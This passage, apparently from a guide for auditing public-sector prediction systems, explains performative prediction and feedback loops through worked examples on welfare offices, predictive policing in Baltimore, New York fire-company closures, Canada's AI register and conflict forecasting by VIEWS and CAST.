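Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases, which makes the best model hard to find. Ordinary retraining avoids this difficulty by treating the data produced by the last model as fixed and finding the θ that fits them best. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

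An office can check whether a model is stable by retraining once on enough data. Checking whether it is optimal is much harder, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, because the office would need to know how every other possible model would perform on the data it would itself produce.

The two can differ even in a simple case. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and the same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical employment office. Half its clients belong to group A and half to group B. If the office treated everyone alike, 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would still be unemployed after a year. These rates lie 10 points either side of 50 per cent, so μ = 0.1. The model predicts a rate of 0.5 + θ for group A and 0.5 − θ for group B. The office gives more training to people it expects to find work, so each percentage point of difference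 between the predicted rates adds 0.2 points to the difference between the actual rates. The strength of the feedback is therefore ε = 0.2.

Training the first model on the original data gives θ = 0.1. Once the office acts on that model, group A's rate rises to 0.5 + 0.1 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.62, so retraining gives θ = 0.12. The next round gives θ = 0.1 + (0.2 × 0.12) = 0.124, and the sequence settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125. The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167.

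| Model | Predicted unemployment, A and B | Actual unemployment, A and B | Actual gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distinction (θ = 0) | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% | 20 points | 0.2500 |
| First model (θ = 0.1) | 60% and 40% | 62% and 38% | 24 points | 0.2360 |
| Stable model (θ = 0.125) | 62.5% and 37.5% | 62.5% and 37.5% | 25 points | 0.2344 |
| Optimal model (θ = 0.167) | 66.7% and 33.3% | 63.3% and 36.7% | 26.7 points | 0.2333 |

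The stable model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates match the actual rates, so an auditor who compared the two would find no fault. Yet the model has helped to widen the gap from 20 points to 25. The optimal model has the lowest error and the widest gap. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, which makes their outcomes more extreme and so easier to predict. Half of all clients stay unemployed in every row, so better predictions have not raised overall employment. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and a government that wanted a smaller gap would have to make that a separate goal.

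### Whether retraining converges

The office's model settled because the feedback was weak. Each round of retraining cut the remaining distance to the stable value by four fifths, from 0.025 to 0.005 to 0.001. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount.
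- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.
- γ, the strong convexity, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model.

Retraining will converge on a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Each round then multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was. If any of the conditions fails, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

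One of the paper's examples of such a failure can be restated for a health ministry that sends extra medicine to a clinic whenever a model predicts at least a 50 per cent chance of a shortage. The model predicts a shortage, the medicine arrives and the clinic does not run out. Retrained on that outcome, the model predicts no shortage, so the ministry sends nothing and the clinic runs out. With repeated retraining, the predictions alternate for ever. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts exactly 50 per cent every time, just enough to trigger the delivery. A model that always predicted a 100 per cent chance of a shortage would have a much larger error but would keep the clinic equally well supplied.

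An office chooses its own loss function, so its analysts can usually calculate β and γ. Estimating ε requires evidence of how the data respond to noticeably different models, which an office that has used only one model lacks. The theory still helps with planning, because Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most proportional to ε/γ. Where people barely respond to predictions, the difference between the two models therefore matters little.

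A strong response also makes it harder to learn from new data. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) show in *Performative Learning Theory* that when a model is trained on a sample and then applied to a wider population, the guarantee on its accuracy weakens as its predictions change more of the sample. In the worst case, which they call an "empirical echo chamber", people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite.

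They illustrate this with 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3 per cent) had changed in at least one recorded respect. The data contained no real predictions, so the authors treated these changes as if they were responses to predictions. They could then guarantee with 95 per cent probability that the model's error would exceed its training error by no more than 0.3, on a scale where a fifty-fifty guess scores 0.69. The assumed responses accounted for 0.29 of that margin, and the true difference could be far smaller. The authors suggest keeping the original model and using later data to estimate how strongly people respond. That advice suits an office in otherwise stable conditions, but a recession could make the original model out of date for reasons unrelated to its use.

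### Baltimore's changing crime patterns

Both theories assume that nothing outside the loop changes. The urn's crime rates are fixed, and Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data whenever an office deploys it. Semsar and colleagues relaxed this assumption by running three patrol methods on real crime records from Baltimore, for 300 simulated days from 1 January 2019. One method was PredPol's algorithm. The other two represented traditional hot spots policing, with one mapping the density of crime over the past month and the other over the past year.

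Each day, a method assigned 40 or 400 officers to neighbourhoods. An officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime in their assigned neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75 per cent chance. In half of the eight settings, the methods also received residents' reports, which covered 40 per cent of all crimes. The settings also differed in whether they included every type of crime or only aggravated assault.

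With PredPol, the distribution of patrols across neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight settings, as expected from the urn model. The gap in average patrol share between Black and White neighbourhoods widened in four settings and narrowed in the other four. Where it narrowed, one group of neighbourhoods had started with a higher average share and patrols were shifting towards the other group, so the gap passed through zero. An auditor who measured the gap during that shift would have reported that the system was becoming fairer.

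Semsar and colleagues conclude that amplification can subside and then intensify again, because a change in reported crime draws patrols to a new area, where they start to concentrate once more. Their simulation gives stronger evidence that amplification can subside than that it can intensify again, because they did not extend the runs to see whether the gaps reopened. Over a longer period, they could not have separated the loop's effects from changes in crime itself. Their results still show that the urn model's steady concentration on one area is a special case.

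The direction of the bias also depended on the data. PredPol moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it was trained on aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most settings when it was trained on all crimes. It detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in patrol share in five, although its bias grew faster than the other methods' did on most measures. Hot spots policing had a feedback loop too, so a city that dropped the software and returned to hot spot maps would still have the problem.

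The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred, uses the same reporting rate for every neighbourhood and assumes that patrols never deter anyone, so it is better evidence of how these methods respond to changing data than of how fairly police would treat people in Baltimore.

### Detecting drift that a model causes

Many offices monitor a model by checking whether its error rises. This can miss a self-fulfilling loop, because the loop makes predictions more accurate. In the employment office, the error fell at each stage while the gap widened. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues tested a standard error-based detector on simulated loops of this kind, and it failed in every scenario. A detector that monitored the incoming cases did much better when a model was causing the change, but it could not distinguish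 the model's influence from an outside cause.

The researchers propose a test called CheckerBoard to separate the two. Suppose a grants office sorts applicants into bands by turnover. For a trial period it approves alternate bands, regardless of merit, then swaps the approved and refused bands. If businesses apply more often when their band is approved and less often when it is refused, the decisions are causing the change, since a recession would be unlikely to follow the same timetable.

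In simulations, the test raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs without a loop. It worked best before the office's normal model had shaped the data, because a loop that has settled no longer produces any change to detect. It failed completely on card transactions of which only 0.17 per cent were fraudulent, which is a serious limitation for offices that look for rare offences. The researchers added artificial drift to real datasets because they knew of none in which anyone had identified drift caused by a model. The test also requires deliberately wrong decisions, which would be hard to defend if they stopped someone's benefit.

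Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, describe a simpler test that an office can run before it trains a model. It assigns predictions to people at random, acts on them as usual and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Random assignment matters because people with high and low scores from a real model would differ anyway. The minimum number of people in each group is

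*N* = 3.841 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²),

where *s* is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates, *d* is the difference between them and 3.841 is the cut-off for a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

Suppose a tax office wants to know whether labelling people as likely defaulters and demanding larger instalments from them raises defaults from 10 to 12 per cent. The formula gives about 1,880 people in each group, or about 7,220 for a rise from 10 to 11 per cent. At these sizes the test would find the effect only about half the time, and an 80 per cent chance would require roughly twice as many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. A small office that finds nothing has therefore not shown that its predictions are harmless. The simple version of the test also assumes that the effect is the same for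 everyone, so it could miss a label that helps some people and harms others.

### What a small random sample adds

Some methods try to do without random assignment. Fybish and Susnjak describe one that gives the new model the old model's predictions as an extra input, so that it can learn what effect they had. This works only if the data allow analysts to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the facts it was based on. They may be unable to do this if everyone with the same record received the same score and treatment.

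*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) defines two effects. The deployment effect is the change in the average outcome caused by using a system instead of not using it. The retraining effect is the change caused by replacing one version with the next. In the paper's simulated example, retraining makes the average outcome worse because the second version learns from outcomes that the first one improved, as with the hospital's readmission model. The paper proves that an office cannot determine either effect from ordinary records without a randomised experiment or further assumptions. One such assumption is that the model affects outcomes only through something the office records, such as the treatment each person received.

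Even a random sample that is too small to measure a rate precisely can expose a large error. After a year with its model, the invented benefits office had no fraud among wage earners on file, although the true rate was 4 per cent. One confirmed case would show that the file was wrong. If the office made 200 of its inspections at random, about 100 would fall on wage earners, and it would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one fraud among them. With 50 random inspections, the chance would be about 64 per cent.

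The office has to mark the random cases and analyse them separately, or give them the correct weight. Suppose the officer in the urn model spends 10 per cent of days in an area chosen by coin toss, but adds every discovery to the same urn. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent and no residents' reports, the lower-crime area's share of patrols settles at about 32 per cent, well below the 47.6 per cent that would be proportionate to its crime. The random patrols stop the runaway, but the other 90 per cent still distort the record. Dividing each discovery by its area's share of patrols would remove the remaining error, as long as police find crimes at their true rate.

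If decisions affect only which cases enter the record, the office needs to inspect a random sample of low-scoring cases, which intrudes on some honest people. If decisions change the outcome, it needs to know what happens to a random sample of high-scoring people when nobody acts on the score. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals keeping a hold-out group, whose members get standard care whatever the model predicts, and retraining the model on their outcomes. For a readmission model, this means withholding extra follow-up from some of the patients most likely to need it, so a hospital would have to justify the group as it would any other trial on patients.

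## Checking what the system leaves out about the institution using it

The formulas for a feedback loop assume that an office always acts on a score in the same way. In the urn model, the officer patrols whichever area matches the ball drawn. Real officials ignore some scores, run short of staff, answer to ministers and use software whose settings a supplier chose. A system's institutional context is the laws, budgets, incentives, routines and personal judgement that surround it. If these change, the loop can behave quite differently from what the formulas predict.

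### Five questions for a system's owner

Computer scientists often describe a program only by its inputs and outputs. This abstraction lets them reuse the same code for many tasks. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that abstraction fails when the goal is fairness or justice, because fairness is a property of the whole court or welfare office, not of its software alone. The paper names five "traps" and suggests that designers work through them in reverse, starting with whether to build anything. The table follows that order, with questions for an auditor, who usually arrives after the system is running. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* has similar questions for developers.

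| Trap | What the designers overlooked | Question for the system's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Solutionism | The best answer may not involve technology | What would the office do if it switched the system off, and has anyone compared the results? |
| Ripple effect | A new tool changes how people behave and what they value | What do staff, managers and the public do differently now, and how do you know? |
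| Formalism | No formula captures everything that people mean by fairness | Who chose the definition of fairness, and how can an affected person dispute it? |
| Portability | A tool made for one setting may mislead in another | Where did the developers first use it, and which of their assumptions have you tested here? |
| Framing | The model is only one part of what produces the outcome | How often do staff depart from the output, and in whose cases? |

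An auditor can often use figures to check what a system leaves out about the institution using it. In many American courts, a judge sees a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing, then decides whether to release that person before trial. Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, and its vendor guarantees equal treatment. Judges follow every recommendation to detain. They accept 76 of the 80 release recommendations in one group but only 60 in the other, so they detain 24 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. The detention rates differ by 16 percentage points even though the tool's recommendations meet the vendor's guarantee.

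The formalism trap explains why two sides can disagree even when both have correct figures. ProPublica journalists showed that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had unequal error rates across groups. Its maker replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. Which measure matters more is not a mathematical question, because it depends on what an error does to people. Wrongly shortlisting a job candidate wastes an interview, but wrongly rating a defendant as dangerous may keep an innocent person in jail.

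Fairness also depends on procedure. Under an American guideline on job discrimination, an investigator first checks whether one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of another's. The employer can then argue that its test is necessary for the job, and the complainant can propose a less discriminatory one. Software that checks only the 80 per cent figure leaves out the employer's defence and the complainant's alternative.

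Selbst and colleagues illustrate portability with French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for power. Statistical methods can adjust a model for differences between two sets of data, but they would not reveal this kind of problem. Even neighbouring courts may differ too much to share a tool.

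Ripple effects are harder to foresee. A judge may defer to a score at first and ignore it a year later. Criminal law recognises at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence, and a dangerousness score can make judges concentrate on the one purpose that is quantified. A new government may also take a tool that its predecessor bought to reduce the jail population and use it to keep more people in jail.

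The solutionism question is whether an alternative would make the score unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with non-violent offences by default. In the invented benefits office, a clearer form might prevent more wrong payments than any ranking of claims would catch.

Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and earlier sociology, so they identify errors to look for but don't measure how common they are. Their argument also sets no limit on how much of the surrounding institution to examine, since every office is part of a larger government. They accept this, and advise designers to evaluate at least one technical and one social element and to state where they drew the boundary. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) gives a more technical list of five mismatches for offices that allocate scarce help. Three concern data: distribution shift, biased labels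 and the influence of past decisions. The other two arise when staff use the output, because an office has several goals and its caseworkers can overrule the model.

### How a purchase can set policy

The owner may be unable to answer these questions because a supplier made the relevant choices. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) gives the example of Eric Loomis, who challenged Wisconsin's use of COMPAS in his sentencing. In 2017 the federal government's lawyer advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case. He conceded that the use of gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question, but thought this case unsuitable because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that the state left that choice to the vendor. They found no sign that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about it, although its courts had used the score in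 thousands of cases.

A supplier makes policy whenever it decides what a model should predict, which data to train it on or how to weigh one kind of mistake against another. Suppose a benefits office buys software that recommends when to suspend payments, and by default the software treats missing a fraud as ten times as harmful as suspending an honest person's payment. If the chance of fraud is *p*, the expected harm is 10*p* from paying and 1 − *p* from suspending, so the software will recommend suspension whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. It will therefore recommend suspending all claims with a 10 per cent chance of fraud, although nine in ten of those claimants are honest. If the two mistakes were weighted equally, the threshold would be 50 per cent. A parliament might debate such a change for months if it appeared in a bill, but the supplier can make it by changing a setting.

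Procurement law does little to reveal such choices. It is meant to secure good prices and fair competition, and in the United States usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. An agency that writes a regulation has to give reasons and consider public comments, but it can buy software without doing either. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat these design choices as policy decisions, and to buy systems that let staff see and question the value judgements built into them. An auditor can start by asking for a list of the settings and who approved each one.

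A study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, which Mulligan and Bamberger cite, provides some evidence that agencies don't know what they have bought. Brauneis and Goodman requested public records about six programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how they would judge its success. But an agency that fails to produce a document may be withholding it. Of 16 courts asked about one risk tool, 15 gave no information, and most courts said they were exempt from the records law.

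### What Canada's AI register contains

A public register of AI systems should make this kind of request less necessary. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. They came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. About 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees to use. Departments had built 43 per cent of the systems in-house and bought 38 per cent from vendors. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

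Das and colleagues sorted the text of each entry using *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), which covers the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion of the staff who use it. They found plenty about technical capabilities and saving time, but the entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure. Some entries described a system as a pilot, which at least signals uncertainty, but many entries for systems that classify or summarise material did not mention the possibility of error.

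Fuzzy Search, a border agency system, ranks possible matches and raises security flags on travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a flag, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is a hint or automatically triggers a search. "Internal use" is also a poor measure of risk, because a tool used only by officials, like Fuzzy Search, can still affect who gets stopped at the border.

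A register, whether voluntary or required by law, records what departments disclose and cannot show how their staff work. Canada's register includes fields for a system's description, users, developer, data sources and results, but none specifically for training or error rates. Departments may therefore have left out some of this information because the form had no field for it, and a department that did not mention its training course may still run a good one. Of the systems, 44 per cent were still in development and may not have had any trained users to describe. Das and colleagues also do not count the entries that omit training or uncertainty, and they did not measure agreement between independent coders, so "rarely" is their own reading of the text.

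The register can also omit whole systems. Chinook, a tool that immigration staff use to process visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name, though Das and colleagues acknowledge that it may be listed under another one.

To learn how staff work, somebody has to watch them. Saxena and colleagues spent eight months in a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. They concluded that relying heavily on algorithms to serve bureaucratic processes can harm professional judgement, but that algorithms can support that judgement if the agency's procedures fully back it. Their study describes daily practice in much more detail than a register entry does, but it covers only one agency with about 900 families. An auditor could use the register to choose which systems to examine, then spend a few days observing the people who use them.

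### What researchers have studied

Academic research also leaves gaps. *Decoding development* (Anggunia, Sowell and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) reviewed 207 publications on AI and related techniques in development planning and sorted the uses by stage of the policy cycle. The largest share, 29 per cent, concerned identifying resources and constraints. Only 10 per cent concerned evaluation, when a government would find out whether its plan had worked. About 61 per cent of the cases dealt with physical planning, such as land use, and 16 per cent with social and economic planning. Only six cases involved planning development programmes.

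A government that relied on this literature would find many methods for making plans and few for checking them, which matters if the results of one plan become the data for the next. But the review covers published papers, not deployed systems. A ministry may evaluate its programmes with software that no academic has written about, and many published models are never used outside universities. The 10 per cent figure measures how much attention researchers give to evaluation and does not show how many governments evaluate their plans.

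*Conditions of benefits and risks when algorithmic technology is implemented* (2026), a review of 157 works on policing and fraud detection, found that engineers focused on potential benefits and identified conditions that favour them, such as a system's alignment with legal and policy objectives. Social scientists, especially in public administration, focused on risks, such as those of systems designed around a model of threat. The review recommends that the two groups collaborate more closely.

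The two sides may have studied different systems, so the split doesn't show which is right about any particular system, or even that they disagree. An engineer may have tested a fraud model on old records, while a sociologist interviewed people accused of fraud on the basis of a different model. A vendor and a campaigner can each cite a long list of accurate papers, so an auditor should check whether any of those papers studied a system like the one under review, in an office like the one using it.

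### Unlike systems under one name

"A system like the one under review" is harder to find than it sounds, because researchers use "AI" for very different things. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, propose five categories, divided at the points where a technical difference changes what officials or citizens can do:

- In a hand-coded system, people write the rules, as they did for Florida's benefits platform. Errors usually come from a rule that somebody coded wrongly.
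- A glass-box system learns its rules from data, but an expert can read them. Allegheny County's child-welfare score, which runs from 1 to 20, comes from a formula whose weights an auditor can inspect.
- A black-box system learns rules that even experts cannot usefully read, so an auditor has to test how it behaves. Amazon abandoned a recruitment model of this kind after it penalised applications that mentioned women's colleges or sports.
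- A general-purpose system starts from a model that its supplier trained for many tasks. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told businesses that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.
- An agentic system takes a series of actions towards a goal. Estonia is developing its Bürokratt assistant in this direction, and officials would have to monitor such a system while it runs.

These differences also affect the feedback loop. An office can decide when to retrain its own black-box model, but it may not control when a supplier changes a general-purpose one. Canada's 409 entries include translation software, a programming assistant and risk scores for parcels, so readers can learn little about any of them from a single percentage for the whole register.

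Rystrøm and colleagues then examined 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025. In 55 per cent, they could not tell which type of system the paper studied. Another problem, found in 31 per cent, was citing problems with one type of system to justify the work and then studying a different type, and 41 per cent drew conclusions broader than their evidence allowed. None studied an agentic system, although selecting highly cited papers makes recent topics less likely to be included.

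The rates depend on a strict rule under which one mismatched claim was enough to count against a paper. But a second reader, who removed 20 of the 148 criticisms, could not add any, so some faults probably went uncounted. Readers did not code the same papers independently, so the reliability of their judgements is unknown. The general complaint still seems sound. For example, evidence that people distrust an unreadable risk score doesn't show how they would react to a chatbot that writes out its reasons.

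### The New York fire models

People can inspect a formula and still disagree about what happened when a government used it. In 1968 New York City's fire department began working with the New York City–Rand Institute, an offshoot of the RAND Corporation, on where to place its fire companies. A company is a crew with its own engine or ladder truck, and several can share a station. Alarms had been rising fast. In November 1972, according to the project's own account, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. It also began sending fewer companies to less serious alarms in areas with many fires.

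According to an article hosted by the fire officers' union, UFOA, a model predicted response time from the size of an area and the number of fire companies available there. Planners then tried to balance response times across the city by closing or moving companies where responses were fastest and opening them where responses were slowest.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this could look sensible. It assumes that the average travel distance is proportional to the square root of the area per available company. Four companies cover 4 square kilometres in a dense district and four cover 36 square kilometres in a suburb, so journeys in the suburb are three times as long. If the city moves one company from the dense district to the suburb, the average journey falls by 11 per cent in the suburb and rises by 15 per cent in the dense district. Suburban journeys shorten by about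 twice the distance that the others lengthen, because they were so much longer to begin with.

The result depends on how many companies are free. Suppose two of the dense district's companies are already fighting fires when another alarm comes in. After the move, one company is left instead of two, so the average journey is 41 per cent longer. A planner who used typical availability would underestimate the harm on the worst nights. Response time is also a proxy for the death and damage the city wants to reduce.

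In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), the epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who had campaigned against the closures since the 1970s, largely blame the Institute's recommendations for the fires that consumed much of the South Bronx in that decade. If they are right, there was also a feedback loop, because closures that let fires spread would have changed the fire data used for later plans. Joe Flood's 2010 book *The Fires* made a similar case. *Pencil Pushers the Culprit in New York Fires* (Halbur, 2010) summarises the book as an account of money-saving cuts that led to deadly fires in the poorest neighbourhoods.

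Four of the modellers, Chaiken, Ignall, Kolesar and Walker, answered the Wallaces in 1980 in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*. They complained that the couple were repeating old allegations about New York in reply to a paper that barely mentioned the city. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) later presented emergency services as an area where such models have had an unusually large practical effect. The Wallaces would agree that the effect was large but dispute that it was good.

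Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's rebuttal, *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, is the most detailed defence. Wolfe knew the fire chief John O'Hagan well and is openly on his side. She writes that RAND was "not in the room when the decisions were made", and that it stated the limits of its work in its reports. She counts 28 companies disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977, although her borough figures for openings add up to 21. The Bronx gained ten and lost five. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the count starts seven years before the 1972 closures, and the department created ten companies across the city in 1967 and 1968 alone.

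Wolfe also reports that during the city's fiscal crisis the department's workforce fell by 19 per cent and its number of companies by 7 per cent. If both figures are right, each remaining company had about 13 per cent fewer staff on average. A model for placing companies cannot explain that reduction, which may have slowed firefighting even in districts that kept all their companies.

Part of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one. The closures cannot have caused the first rise in fires, since Wolfe's figures show alarms doubling between 1964 and 1970. The fiscal crisis of 1975 cannot explain the closures of 1972, when the department's budget was still growing. Money best explains how far the city cut its workforce, while the model is more relevant to which neighbourhoods lost a company. To estimate the damage done by the choice of neighbourhoods, a researcher would compare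 losses there with losses in similar neighbourhoods that kept their companies, before and after each closure, and allow for smaller crews. Wolfe criticises Flood for lacking this kind of analysis, but her own citywide totals don't provide it. On the evidence here, the closures may well have made a bad situation worse in some places, but nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the model and how much from the budget.

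Residents had trouble producing evidence at the time. In *Towns v. Beame* (1974), a federal court considered a challenge to the planned closure of eight fire companies. The court required the plaintiffs to prove the racial composition of each affected area. Their only evidence of this came from a former deputy fire chief, a lieutenant and a state assemblyman, none of whom claimed expertise in demography. A city that uses a model to choose closures could publish the racial composition of the areas affected by every option before it decides.

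### A readiness test

Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, offer a way to raise such matters before a system goes live. Their Institutional Alignment Readiness framework assesses whether a particular institution can use a particular system at a particular scale. It has five items, each with evidence that an auditor can ask to see:

| Item | Evidence to ask for | What can happen without it |
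|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | A documented approval route, a named authority for stopping the rollout, a training plan and a timetable that suits the service | Approvals stall, or the system reaches staff who are not ready |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Data that represent the people affected, agreements to share them and rules for deleting them | The model does well in development, but the office cannot get the data it needs for wider use |
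| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers with power to override the system, and services to which they can refer people | Review becomes a formality |
| Fiscal sustainability | A budget for maintenance and retraining after the pilot | The system works until the project money ends |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis for using the data, consent procedures and a way to contest results | The office has to delay, restrict or suspend the system |

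Reviewers use the framework to decide whether a system is unready, or ready for internal validation, a limited pilot or wider deployment. It doesn't produce a score. Some gaps, such as having no legal right to share the data, should stop a project. Others, such as a shortage of trained operators, may limit it to a small pilot. Legara and colleagues recommend that technical, legal and frontline staff carry out the review with an outsider, and repeat it at each stage.

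The five items come from two projects in a large public education system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs to identify children who may need a health referral. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, but took more than another six months to extend data collection to other schools because each required approval and access. The system has since run in about a dozen schools. The other project looks for signs of learning difficulty in recordings of children reading aloud. It replaced an earlier plan for which the data did not exist. Before wider use, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigmatising labels and a formal route to specialist help.

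Both cases show that a working model can be ready long before the institution is ready to use it. They do not validate the framework, because Legara and colleagues derived its items from the same two projects, and neither project has reached full deployment. Nobody has shown that systems that pass the review do better than those that fail it. Legara and colleagues describe the items as practical questions, not a validated instrument, and say independent teams must repeat the work in other sectors and countries before anyone recommends the framework for general use. Two cases from one school system are not enough to support their claim that each of the five items is independently necessary. They also left out public trust and political backing, which they considered too hard for a project team to assess or change.

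The framework has no separate item for feedback, so an auditor should add one. Under data maturity, the auditor can ask which future records the system's own decisions will alter. Under fiscal sustainability, the auditor can ask whether the budget covers random inspections every year. If the invented benefits office had budgeted for retraining but not for random inspections, it would be justified in running a pilot at most, however well the model had scored in testing.

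## Checking how far the predictions depend on international politics

A government office can pass every item of a readiness review and still rely on predictions that another country's decisions can make unreliable. Forecasts of wars and food crises are the clearest case. The systems that produce them are trained on reported deaths and on surveys funded by foreign donors, and the governments and armed groups concerned can read the forecasts. Conflict data are also harder to check than benefits data, because an office can inspect a random sample of claims but can't send inspectors to a random sample of battlefields.

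### How VIEWS and CAST work

Two public systems forecast armed conflict across the world. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), and PRIO (2025) summarised the system's forecasts for 2026. ACLED, which records political violence, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST) and explains it in *CAST methodology*.

| | VIEWS | CAST |
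|---|---|---|
| Target | Deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government | Number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians |
| Horizon | Up to three years, with a new forecast every month | The next six four-week periods, with a new forecast every week |
| Places | Countries, and small grid squares in some regions | Provinces, countries and the world |
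| Inputs | Past violence, social and economic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions | Recent violence there and in neighbouring provinces, types of armed group, recent peace agreements, population, infant mortality and political institutions |
| Accuracy | Named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023 | ACLED publishes accuracy measures for past forecasts beside each new one |

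CAST makes separate forecasts for each province, each country and the world, so the numbers may not add up. For example, it might predict 20, 30 and 45 events in a country's three provinces, a total of 95, but 105 for the whole country. A second step adjusts all four numbers as little as possible so that the provinces sum to the national total. CAST then uses its past errors to calculate a range. If it predicts 40 events in a province where 95 per cent of its past predictions were between 12 events too low and 25 too high, the range runs from about 15 to 52. Its data begin in 2018, so a province that has been quiet since then will usually have small errors and a narrow range, even though a new war there would be the most serious event to miss.

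VIEWS takes its outcome data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which counts deaths in organised violence. In the forecasting competition that Hegre et al. (2025) describe, teams had to predict UCDP's "best" estimate of deaths for each month, by country or by grid square, and say how uncertain they were. According to a progress report by PRIO (2025), Conflictology, a benchmark that VIEWS supplied, led both rankings in February 2025. In an earlier competition, a model that always predicted no change beat most entrants on common measures.

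Naming seven of the ten deadliest countries is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Wars tend to last, so an auditor should ask how many of the ten were already on the previous year's list. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) gives another reason to ask. It tested HydraNet, a model that uses only the pattern of past violence and no political or economic data. HydraNet beat the 2020 version of VIEWS at ranking places by risk for all three types of violence tested, though the comparison left out the Middle East and VIEWS has since changed its model.

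Relying on past violence can also spread a forecast too widely. In *The geometry of conflict* (2026), the VIEWS forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid squares, but only seven squares had that many. The example comes from the developers of a rival model, which predicted eight such squares, so it may not be typical.

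### The 2026 forecast so far

VIEWS based its forecast for 2026 on data up to October 2025. It predicted 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine and Israel and 4,300 in Sudan, each well below the toll there for the first ten months of 2025. PRIO says the model allowed for the possibility that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza would end, and that its forecasts tend to be conservative.

Our World in Data (2026) has since published UCDP's provisional counts for January to June 2026, which allow a partial check:

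| Country | VIEWS forecast for all of 2026 | State-based deaths recorded, January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Palestine and Israel | 7,700 | About 770 |
| Pakistan | 2,000 | At least 1,550 |
| Nigeria | 1,900 | 1,556 |
| Yemen | 1,300 | 177 |
| Lebanon | No more than about 1,200, since it was outside the top ten | 4,365 |

The figure for Palestine and Israel relies on subtracting deaths in Lebanon from a regional total, and Pakistan's is a minimum because it omits civilians. If the second half of the year resembles the first, deaths in Nigeria and Pakistan will be more than 50 per cent above the forecast, while deaths in Yemen, Palestine and Israel will be far below it. By June, deaths in Lebanon were more than three times the highest possible forecast. UCDP's provisional counts are often too low, so the shortfalls may shrink, but late reports are unlikely to close the large gap for Palestine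 and Israel.

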